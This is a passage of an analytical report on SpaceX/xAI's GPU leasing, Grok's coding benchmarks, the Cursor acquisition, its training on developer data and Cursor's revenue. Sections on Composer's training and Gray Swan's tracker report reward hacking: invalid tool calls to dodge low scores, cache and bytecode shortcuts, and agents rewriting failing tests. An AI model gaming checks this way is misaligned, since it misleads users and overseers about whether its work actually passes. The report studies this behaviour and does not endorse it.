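The two leases covered about 435,000 GPUs, while The Information had put xAI's whole fleet at around 500,000. Without new chips, only about 65,000 would have remained for Grok and Cursor together. But SpaceX kept adding capacity, which had reached 1.4 gigawatts by early August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). At the power use that SemiAnalysis estimated for Colossus II, the additional 0.4 gigawatts could run about 220,000 GPUs, so SpaceX could plausibly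 serve its tenants and still train its own models.

Constantin's article offers a different defence, that SpaceX gave up Colossus 1 because of technical faults, not a surplus. This is convincing for training but much less so for running Grok, because Anthropic wanted the same building to run Claude. If Grok had been short of capacity for its users, SpaceX could have used Colossus 1 to serve them. SpaceX was able to hand over the whole site within a month, which suggests that Grok's users did not need it.

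Renting computing capacity to a rival does not prove that a company's own product is weak. Google sells computing to Anthropic through its cloud business while developing its own Gemini models, and in June it was so short of capacity that it rented some from SpaceX. Google described that lease as a bridge to meet unexpectedly high demand for its business AI products. A company may also rent out chips it could use itself if a tenant will pay more than the company's own products would earn with them.

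*xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) compared xAI to a real estate investment trust, a company that owns property and rents it out. Anthropic had good reason to pay a high price. According to Alderson, it had been so short of capacity that it made use of Claude at busy hours count more heavily against subscribers' limits. SpaceX also wanted to show investors growing AI revenue before its share offering, and it could build data centres quickly. Alderson thought all three factors probably played a part. They could explain the rent even if Grok was not failing, but they explain it more easily if SpaceX had spare chips.

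Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported third-quarter AI revenue of $7.6 billion, nearly triple the earlier figure and more than the revenue of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Three months of Anthropic's full lease fee come to $3.75 billion, so one tenant accounted for about half the revenue of the AI business, which also included Grok, X and, from 14 August, Cursor.

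By November, SpaceX no longer treated its GPUs as spare capacity. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk had told engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence and warned that renting them out might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. Cursor, by then part of SpaceX, had told customers when the purchase closed that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", but its training runs now had to be worth more to SpaceX than the rent Anthropic or Google would pay for the same chips.

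## Grok's weakness in coding and its limited use inside Musk's companies

xAI's large stock of GPUs had not made Grok good at programming. On 11 March 2026, less than six weeks before SpaceX signed the option, Musk said at a conference that "Grok is currently behind in coding". He had arrived late, he explained, because he had been in a giant staff meeting about how to overtake competitors in coding, as Tangermann reported in *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*. Independent tests from that spring bear him out.

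### Coding scores in April 2026

When the companies signed on 19 April, most of xAI's customers had Grok 4.20. Its successor, Grok 4.3, had appeared in the app two days earlier as a trial version for subscribers paying $300 a month, according to Chatly's *A Silent Drop From xAI*. xAI released it fully on 30 April. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 three days before the signing. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4 and released GPT-5.5 within the week.

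Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ran all of these on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model must complete by entering commands in a terminal. In a sample task from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the model has to train a program under 150 megabytes that classifies at least 62% of a hidden set of Yelp reviews correctly. A model that fails any of the automated tests gets no credit for the task. Vals AI used the same agent harness for every model, so the differences in score come from the models.

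| Model | Developer | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 73.2% | $1.82 | 38 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 68.5% | $0.98 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 59.6% | $0.52 | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 58.4% | $0.51 | 17 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 57.3% | $0.19 | 13 minutes |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 43.5% | $1.12 | 33 minutes |
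| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 40.5% | $0.15 | 3 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.7 completed 61 of the 89 tasks, Grok 4.20 completed 36, and Grok 4.3 completed about 39. The small improvement between the two Grok models could be due to chance, but Grok 4.3's gap of more than 20 tasks to Claude is too large to be. Grok 4.3 also scored lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a November 2025 model that scored 55%, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

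Grok's low prices did not make up for this. AI companies bill by the token, a short piece of text. xAI charged a quarter of Anthropic's price for each token Grok 4.3 read and a tenth for each one it wrote. Grok 4.3 still took three times as long as Claude Opus 4.7 and cost more per task, so it must have used far more tokens.

Vals AI also tested Grok 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems to fix in open-source software projects. Grok solved 71.4% of them, ranking 57th of 88 models in Vals AI's *Grok 4.3* (2026). That ranking understates Grok's standing in April, because Vals AI kept adding newer models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first in September with 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

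Outside coding, Grok was much closer to its rivals. On the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of different abilities and is run by Artificial Analysis, another testing company, Grok 4.3 scored 53, against 57 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60 for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) placed it just above Claude Sonnet 4.6, which beat it by 16 percentage points on Terminal-Bench. Grok 4.3 also scored 98% on a test of telephone-company customer support. It did less well on office work, where Artificial Analysis expected it to win only about 17% of head-to-head comparisons with GPT-5.5, even after a large improvement over Grok 4.20.

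The Terminal-Bench scores probably understate how weak Grok would have seemed to a programmer in April. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, xAI did not yet have its own coding agent, so anyone who wanted to write software with Grok had to use it through another company's product.

### Who used Grok for coding

Few independent specialists treated Grok as a serious coding model. On 24 April, *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) named eleven models and model families released since early February. The list included Cursor's Composer but not Grok. It ended with "and more", so the omission is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with the scores.

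Businesses were slow to adopt Grok for any purpose. Until mid-2025, its revenue came mostly from Musk's other companies, according to FX Leaders' *Elon Musk Places $60 Billion Bet on AI Coding Startup Cursor*, which retold a Bloomberg story. By then, xAI was pitching Grok to Wall Street firms and US government agencies. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* described the AI unit's adoption by businesses before the purchase as still limited.

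Weak coding was only one possible reason for Grok's limited use. Grok's image generator had let users digitally undress people in photographs, and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it produced more than three million such images in 11 days. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*, the scandal had made Grok harder to sell to companies.

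Musk's own engineers are a better test, because they had good reason to favour Grok if it worked as well as the alternatives. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), published the day after SpaceX announced the option, reported that some people at SpaceX had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Some of Bloomberg's unnamed sources added that certain xAI staff were coding with Claude. "Some" and "certain" could mean a handful of people or most of a department.

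Other reporting suggests that more than a handful of people used Claude, at least at xAI. Its developers used Claude through Cursor until Anthropic cut them off in January 2026, according to the technology reporter Kylie Robison. Tony Wu, one of xAI's founders, told his team by email that productivity would suffer, which would be unlikely if hardly anyone used Claude. But he also wrote that the loss "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models", according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*.

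xAI's staff reportedly found ways around the ban. The Information's *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It* drew on six people involved in the work, who described a long effort to use Anthropic's technology even after the company had withdrawn access. Engineers went through personal accounts and an intermediary service called Blackbox AI, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*.

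The best-documented pressure to use Grok came later, at Tesla. In July 2026 Tesla limited each employee's spending on AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to $200 a week and exempted Grok. Days later Musk told staff in a memo to switch to Grok "when possible", citing its lower cost. Electrek's *Musk tells Tesla staff to switch to Grok* reported that four people familiar with Tesla's internal use had said its engineers broadly preferred Claude.

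By then xAI had released Grok 4.5, a stronger model trained jointly with Cursor. Musk still conceded that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was "definitely better", but said most tasks did not need a model that good. His argument is reasonable for routine work. It may also explain why Tesla used a spending limit, since engineers who could choose freely were choosing the better model.

### What xAI tried before the option

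xAI had been working on coding models well before it approached Cursor. In August 2025 it released Grok Code Fast 1, a small and cheap model, and offered it free for a time through Cursor and other editors. It also took a shortcut that AI companies call distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. xAI trained a coding model directly on text that Claude had produced, according to The Decoder's summary. Musk has said in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called the practice standard in the industry.

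The Information reported in June that four leaders of Grok's coding work had left within months and that fewer than five people remained on the pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training. The company had also lost two or three weeks after an employee accidentally deleted important training data.

Musk reorganised xAI in February and again in March. On 12 March, the day after his remarks at the conference, he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The Financial Times reported the next day that he had ordered layoffs out of frustration with slow progress on coding. Managers from SpaceX and Tesla were auditing xAI's staff to find people they considered weak.

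Nine of the eleven people who founded xAI with Musk had left by mid-March, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Six had left since January, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. Musk had told staff in February that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. That may explain a few of the departures, but it does not easily explain Toby Pohlen's. He left 16 days after Musk put him in charge of Macrohard, a project to build an agent that could do any office job. xAI reportedly paused the project.

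Musk was also recruiting. He apologised on X to good candidates xAI had rejected in earlier years and said he was going back through their applications. His hires included Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, both senior leaders at Cursor, who would report directly to him. The Information's *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding* reported the move in March, along with Musk's prediction that xAI would "catch up and exceed our competitors" in coding by the middle of the year. He expected xAI to match its rivals in AI generally at some point in 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*.

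Musk came close to his coding target with Cursor's help. xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. As a coding agent, it ranked level with GPT-5.5 and just below Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026).

Before settling on the option, xAI also considered a partnership with both Cursor and Mistral, a French language model developer that investors had valued at €11.6 billion. *Elon Musk mulled Mistral deal to take on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Sifted, 2026) cites Business Insider, whose unnamed sources said the talks had taken place in the preceding weeks. Neither Mistral nor xAI had answered Euronews's questions when it published *Elon Musk's xAI discussed partnership with Mistral to try and rival OpenAI* (Davies, 2026).

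Mistral was unlikely to supply the coding model xAI lacked, since its best result in Vals AI's Terminal-Bench list was 30.3%, well below Grok's. Its appeal may have been its experienced team, which knew how to train large models, at a time when xAI was losing such people. The talks also suggest that xAI was not set on buying Cursor from the start.

### Why Grok was behind, and what Cursor could fix

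xAI had enough GPUs to rent some out, so a shortage of computing capacity does not explain Grok's weakness in coding. Reporters and xAI's staff offered other explanations.

One explanation for Grok's weakness in coding is that Musk started late. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, 15 months before xAI released Grok Build. In the meantime, xAI worked on image generation and Macrohard, among other things. But Musk could change xAI's priorities without buying anything, and by March he had done so. Buying Cursor could only save him the time needed to build a similar product.

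Staff turnover must have slowed xAI down, and losing four coding leaders would have hurt its coding work in particular, but turnover is less convincing as the main cause of Grok's weakness in coding. If the departures had simply made xAI worse at training models, Grok should have been weak at everything. Yet Grok 4.3 was roughly level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in general ability and far behind it on terminal tasks.

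Cursor could replace some of the people xAI had lost, but it could not remove the reasons they left. Insiders blamed burnout and the management style of Musk, who would run the combined business. The Next Web doubted that hiring from Cursor would fix xAI's deeper problems, and the same doubt applies to buying the whole company, because engineers can resign after a merger too. When the purchase closed in August, Musk told Cursor's staff that the AI unit had fallen behind and that he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Pearl (2026) noted in *Not 'Used to Losing'* that the account came from five unnamed insiders and that Musk had apparently never addressed the whole staff before.

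A lack of suitable training data best explains a gap this specific. The Financial Times reported that xAI's own staff worried about this. xAI did employ hundreds of experts to train Grok in subjects from finance to science, and in June it put a Starlink engineer in charge of them, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Finished code is easy to find because so much of it is public, but records of how programmers work with an agent are much scarcer. In the gift-card example, the record would include the developer's request, the faulty first edit, the failed test, the correction and the developer's decision to keep it. A company collects such records by running a popular coding agent, which xAI did not have. Training on Claude's output was a substitute, but Anthropic was trying to stop it.

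Without a product, xAI also heard little from programmers about where Grok failed. Even its own engineers were using Claude at work, so they found Claude's faults instead of Grok's.

Cursor could help with both problems. It had the records and the users, and had already improved a model that started at about Grok's level. The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap* reported that Cursor's in-house model was a modified version of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Chinese model. In Vals AI's test, Kimi K2.5 completed 36 of the 89 tasks, the same number as Grok 4.20. If Cursor could turn that model into one its customers would use for daily work, it might do the same with Grok.

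Hiring Milich and Ginsberg gave xAI people who knew how Cursor worked, but not Cursor's data or customers. A purchase would give SpaceX both, but Cursor's customers could still choose Claude or GPT over Grok. As long as they did, SpaceX would learn more about its competitors' mistakes than about Grok's.

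## Models trained together and the use of developers' data

SpaceX said in its prospectus that Cursor's product generated "valuable developer interaction data", such as the prompts programmers write, their rounds of revision and their decisions about how to structure software. It expected this data to improve Grok, and argued that programming was well suited to this because the records are rich in context and their results can be verified. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, five weeks before it owned Cursor. The two companies had trained the model partly on Cursor's data.

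### From a programming session to a better model

The simplest way to use the record of a session like the gift-card fix, from the request to the developer's final decision, is to train a model on it as text. By learning to predict what comes next in the session, the model picks up how programmers phrase requests and how an agent recovers from a failed test. Nobody has to judge whether the session went well, but the model can learn the mistakes along with the corrections.

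The developer's reaction can also serve as a score. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained how Cursor gave users a version of Composer, collected billions of tokens from their sessions and converted their responses into rewards for reinforcement learning. After adjusting the model, Cursor ran its standard tests and released the new version if nothing had become much worse. The cycle took about five hours.

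Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These modest gains nearly isolate the effect of users' reactions, and repeated cycles could add up to more.

Most of Composer's training used simulated sessions, in which a program can check the answer. Records of real work help here by showing which tasks to simulate. For each task the model makes several attempts, and the training program compares them. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the gift-card fix and two pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, and the program rates each attempt by its distance from that average:

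pass: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75; failure: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

Training then makes the steps in the two passing attempts more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. If all eight pass, every rating is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training therefore requires harder tasks as the model improves, so Cursor kept producing new ones.

Some developers also divide these ratings by the spread of scores within the group. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor did not, because the division magnifies trivial differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct.

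Models can also raise their automatic scores by taking shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Cursor's scoring did not penalise it for code it never wrote. Jackson and colleagues reported that Cursor corrected both faults.

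### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. *Introducing Composer 2* called it "frontier-level at coding" and credited the improvement to the company's first continued pretraining run. It did not mention whose model that run started from.

VentureBeat reported that a developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy server and reading the model's identifier. It was Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor had let customers believe that Composer 2 was entirely its own. Its co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the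 hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

The omission mattered to anyone valuing Cursor because it raised the question of how much of Composer was the company's own work. According to eWeek, the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing. The technical report is better evidence because it compares Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 on the same tests.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
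|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

Cursor ran these tests in its own harness, except for Claude's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from Claude Code. Cursor's training added 25 points to Kimi's score on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The last gain is doubtful, because Moonshot reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on that test, less than a point below Composer 2's score.

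The largest gain was on CursorBench, a test that Cursor wrote itself. Its tasks come from Cursor engineers' real sessions, with short, vague requests and a median of 181 changed lines. In the two SWE-bench tests Cursor used for comparison, the median is between 7 and 10 lines. CursorBench may measure real work better, as Cursor argues, or Composer may have become especially good at work that looks like Cursor's. The 14-point gain on Terminal-Bench, which outsiders wrote, suggests that the improvement was at least partly general.

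Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning probably both contributed. Cursor gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, three amounts of continued pretraining and then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code went on to earn higher rewards.

Composer 2 is the model whose gains are easiest to attribute. Comparing it with Kimi, its base model, removes the effect of the base, and Cursor finished Composer 2 before reports emerged that the company was renting GPUs from xAI, so the remaining gain is Cursor's. But the Composer 2 report describes the pretraining data only as a large mix dominated by code, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that gain came from users' records and how much from Cursor's methods.

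### Composer 2.5, with the same base and more training

Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). It was again built on Kimi K2.5, but this time 85% of the computing went into Cursor's own training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor's training used about three times as much computing as Kimi's original training for Composer 2, and about 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5.

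It also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, which are exercises that software generates. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method, in which an agent removes a feature, such as the shop's gift cards, from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it. The feature's original tests then show whether the rebuilt version works. Tasks like this need real codebases, but not records of how anyone used Cursor.

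Cursor also changed how it corrected small mistakes. If a model calls a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the error barely affects the final score. Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at the point of the error and observed how the model's choices changed. It then trained the model to make those better choices without the reminder.

Composer 2.5 found cleverer shortcuts on the harder tasks. On one task, it recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. On another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring software.

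Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points above Composer 2. On a newer version of CursorBench it scored 63.2%, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their default settings. Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its Coding Agent Index after its own testing, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer 2.5 has the same base model as Composer 2, so a new base cannot explain the improvement. Cursor introduced extra computing, harder tasks and better corrections at the same time, and SpaceX may have supplied some of the computing. Business Insider reported in April that xAI would supply GPUs for Composer 2.5, but Cursor's announcement mentions SpaceX's data centre only in connection with a larger model still in training.

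### Grok 4.5

When Grok 4.5 came out in July, Musk called it "an Opus-class model", meaning it was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* said the companies had trained it together on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" that recorded how developers and agents worked with codebases and tools. They added scientific problems, research papers and office work because they wanted a model that did more than write code. Groups of agents built many of the reinforcement learning tasks, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months.

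The base model was also new. Musk said on 25 May that xAI had finished training a model called V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters (the internal numbers set during training). That was three times the size of the model then answering Grok's users, according to AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium*. The timing suggests that V9-Medium became Grok 4.5, but SpaceX did not confirm the size. Handy AI noted that Grok 4.5 came out without a published parameter count or a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests and limits.

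Cursor left CursorBench out of its comparison because an old copy of its own codebase had accidentally been included in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on tasks drawn from the work of Cursor's engineers. Only months earlier, Cursor had presented CursorBench as a way to avoid this problem, which affects public tests. Cursor disclosed the mistake and said it had removed the data for future models.

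Artificial Analysis rated Grok 4.5 level with GPT-5.5 as a coding agent and well above Grok 4.3. Handy AI reported that it used 1.9 million tokens per task, compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5.5. But SpaceX and Cursor had changed the base model, the data and the training tasks at once, and had trained the model on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, according to Engadget. To measure the effect of Cursor's data, they would have had to train a second version without it, and they published no such test.

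Cursor's data and methods are the most likely main cause of Grok's improvement in coding, judging by the earlier models. Grok 4.3 was weak at coding even though its developer had hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so plenty of GPUs had not been enough. Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained on a base that xAI had not made, was strong, which shows that a good coding model did not require a new xAI base. The larger base and broader data may have contributed more to Grok's improvement in office work.

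### Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 and the models of November

Grok 4.6 came later in 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* attributed the model's gains to a longer supplemental training run, a better training recipe and selected data written by other models. The companies also had Grok 4.5 rewrite the example solutions used in training, then filtered out the bad ones. The announcement does not mention a new batch of users' records. Cursor said the model matched GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index, while Free Press Journal cautioned that the other launch figures were the developer's own.

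For Grok 4.7, the companies used a larger base and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gave these coding results:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 37.6% | 37.3% | 57.9% |

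Grok 4.7 nearly doubled its predecessor's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has multi-hour tasks. Either the new base model or the longer training could explain the gain. Grok had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on this kind of work but still trailed Anthropic's Claude by 20 points. In April, Grok 4.3 had trailed Anthropic's best model by 25 points on the older Terminal-Bench 2.0. On DeepSWE, the three companies' models scored about the same.

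Cursor's choice of rival models slightly favors Grok. It compared Grok 4.7 with the newer GPT-6 Astra on office work, where Grok won, but left that model out of the coding table. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis ranked them first and second on its general index, above every Grok model, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). As of early December, no independent coding test comparing Grok 4.7 with those two appears to have come out.

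One independent test did include all three, but it measured cheating. In early December, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) with results from 25 scenarios for AI agents. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

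Testers define cheating differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counts a run in its own tests as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. In the gift-card example, an agent told not to change the tests might rewrite the failing one so that it passes, and the book would still ship free.

Composer took similar shortcuts in training, but Gray Swan's results do not support attributing the cheating simply to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks or to Cursor's data. Anthropic and OpenAI also train coding agents with reinforcement learning, and theirs rarely cheated, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Cursor had no part in developing, cheated most. Differences in how well each company detects and penalises shortcuts are a more plausible cause, though the tracker cannot confirm this.

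The 25 test scenarios are not a sample of daily work, so the result does not mean that Grok cheats on half of a programmer's ordinary jobs. But the models faced the same scenarios, and the gap between 50.9% and 0.8% is too wide to dismiss. It also makes Grok's low price less of an advantage, because a developer who cannot trust a passing test has to spend time checking the code.

### Whose code Cursor could use

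According to the version of Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* in force in June 2026, Cursor would not train on customers' data if they turned on a setting called Privacy Mode. If they turned it off, Cursor could store their code, prompts and editing actions and use them to "train our models".

Companies had more protection than individuals. Cursor turned Privacy Mode on by default for Enterprise customers, and administrators of Team and Enterprise accounts could stop members from turning it off. Cursor said the setting worked the same way for Grok 4.5 as for any other model. The code open to training therefore came mainly from individuals and from teams that had not enforced the setting. This group may have been large. Before the deal, Cursor said only that "more than 50%" of users had Privacy Mode on, according to a passage a user quoted in the Cursor forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1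 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*.

Terms like these were common by 2026. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the Microsoft-owned company would train its models on individual users' prompts and code from its Copilot assistant unless they opted out, but would exclude business plans.

Cursor's central promise did not change after the purchase. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' terms, found the same sentences about training in the version dated 3 September, three weeks after SpaceX took over. However, the words "our models" now covered more, because Cursor belonged to the maker of Grok and any future Grok could count as one of Cursor's own models.

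ConductAtlas recorded changes to other Cursor terms. In July, a week after the release of Grok 4.5, Cursor added SpaceXAI to the model providers whose retention rules users should read. In late August, it deleted two sentences about how it handled codebase embeddings, which are numerical summaries of code that help an agent search it. The deletion left users with less information, but it does not show that Cursor handled the data differently. In early September, Cursor replaced arbitration with lawsuits under Texas law, which customers could file only in Texas. On 1 October, it removed an explicit statement that it did not sell or share personal data for targeted advertising.

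### Objections and replies

In *Warning*, Penn (2026) urged customers without an Enterprise plan to ask Cursor to delete their data before the purchase closed. He wrote that xAI trained on users' data by default and would be able to take over Cursor's existing records without asking for consent. Privacy Mode survived the purchase, which partly answers his concern. The concern was sound for people who had left Privacy Mode off, but his deadline was too late because Cursor's data was already going into Grok 4.5 before SpaceX owned the company.

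Clayton Bax wrote about that early use in Onyx Digital's *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*. He pointed out that Cursor had never explained what its "trillions of tokens" contained. They could be public code, customers' private code, prompts, or records of accepted and rejected edits. Bax also asked whether the data included Enterprise customers and whether anyone could have opted out. Cursor's policy answers those two questions better than Bax allowed, since customers could opt out with Privacy Mode, which Enterprise customers had by default. The policy does not specify what the tokens contained, and customers have only Cursor's word that it kept to the policy.

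An objection based on Cursor's listing in Slack's app directory is harder to answer. Cursor promised there that, even with Privacy Mode off, it would use code data to improve its product "but never for third-party training". SpaceX was a third party until 14 August. Cursor could reply that Grok 4.5, which it called "our most intelligent model", was a joint product, and that its main policy let it train its own models. The policy can fairly be read that way, but the reading is strained when applied to the listing, because a customer who read the listing would hardly have expected the data to help train Grok.

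xAI's handling of code in its own terminal tool gave customers another reason to worry. In July a security researcher found that Grok Build was uploading far more of users' codebases than it needed, possibly including passwords and access keys, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* objected that the tool had neither told developers about the uploads nor asked their permission, and wondered why it did not follow Cursor's practice. SpaceXAI replied that it had turned off default retention on 12 July and was deleting all the coding data it had kept. It also published the tool's source code, which Willison examined. Deletion could not undo the exposure, so Axios advised affected developers to replace their keys and passwords.

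The tool was separate from Cursor at the time, but the two products' names and terms later began to merge. In the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, the user yu-iskw asked whether xAI's policy applied to Grok Bot, another SpaceX product that some Cursor subscribers could use. The reply was that the user's Cursor settings applied, including Privacy Mode.

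Rival AI companies had a separate objection, about their own models' answers. When a developer uses an OpenAI model in Cursor, the session record contains that model's answers, which SpaceX could in principle use for distillation, as xAI reportedly had with Claude's. The market research firm IDC (2026) wrote that such answers could be valuable training data for Grok, and added that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models. Privacy Mode keeps a customer's sessions out of training, but for customers who turn it off, Cursor's published policy makes no separate promise about rivals' answers. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, and that it would stop supplying Cursor.

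## Cursor's revenue, costs and dependence on rival suppliers

OpenAI could cut off Cursor's access to its models because Cursor had always sold other companies' models. Cursor's sales grew extremely fast, but for much of that time it spent more on serving customers than they paid. Whether $60 billion was a sensible price depends on how long Cursor could continue this way.

### Growth from $100 million to $3 billion

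Cursor's annualized revenue passed $100 million in January 2025. Komo's *How much has Anysphere raised?* lists the milestones up to February 2026, and Bloomberg reported on 21 May that the company had reached $3 billion.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Average monthly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $100 million | |
| June 2025 | $500 million | 38% |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | 15% |
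| February 2026 | $2 billion | 26% |
| May 2026 | $3 billion | 14% |

Growth of 14% a month was the slowest in the series, but it would still multiply sales fivefold in a year. The faster growth over the winter followed Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Asplund argued in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* that this model helped Anthropic's own Claude Code overtake Cursor. But Cursor also sold access to Anthropic's models, and its revenue doubled in the three months after the release.

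Cursor's annualized revenue may have risen further by the time SpaceX signed the merger agreement in June. Oninvest cited a Forbes source who put annual revenue above $4 billion shortly before the deal. That must be an annualized figure, because Cursor had not sold nearly that much in any year. A rise from $3 billion to $4 billion in under four weeks would be abrupt even for Cursor. If the $3 billion figure was based on April sales, growth would be about 15% a month, in line with its growth in the spring.

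Actual sales were much lower, at about $1.3 billion from June 2025 to May 2026 if revenue rose in a straight line between the dates in the table. Cursor was still large compared with SpaceX's own AI business. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June version of its prospectus, gives first-quarter revenue of $818 million for the whole AI segment, including advertising on X. That is about $3.3 billion a year, only slightly more than Cursor's annualized revenue in May.

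### How much of the revenue came from companies

Cursor first grew through individual programmers who paid for it themselves. By April 2026, companies accounted for about 60% of revenue, according to The Next Web (2026). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gave the same share for "large corporate buyers" and said more than 50,000 engineering teams used Cursor. Cursor's customers included Nvidia, Uber and Salesforce.

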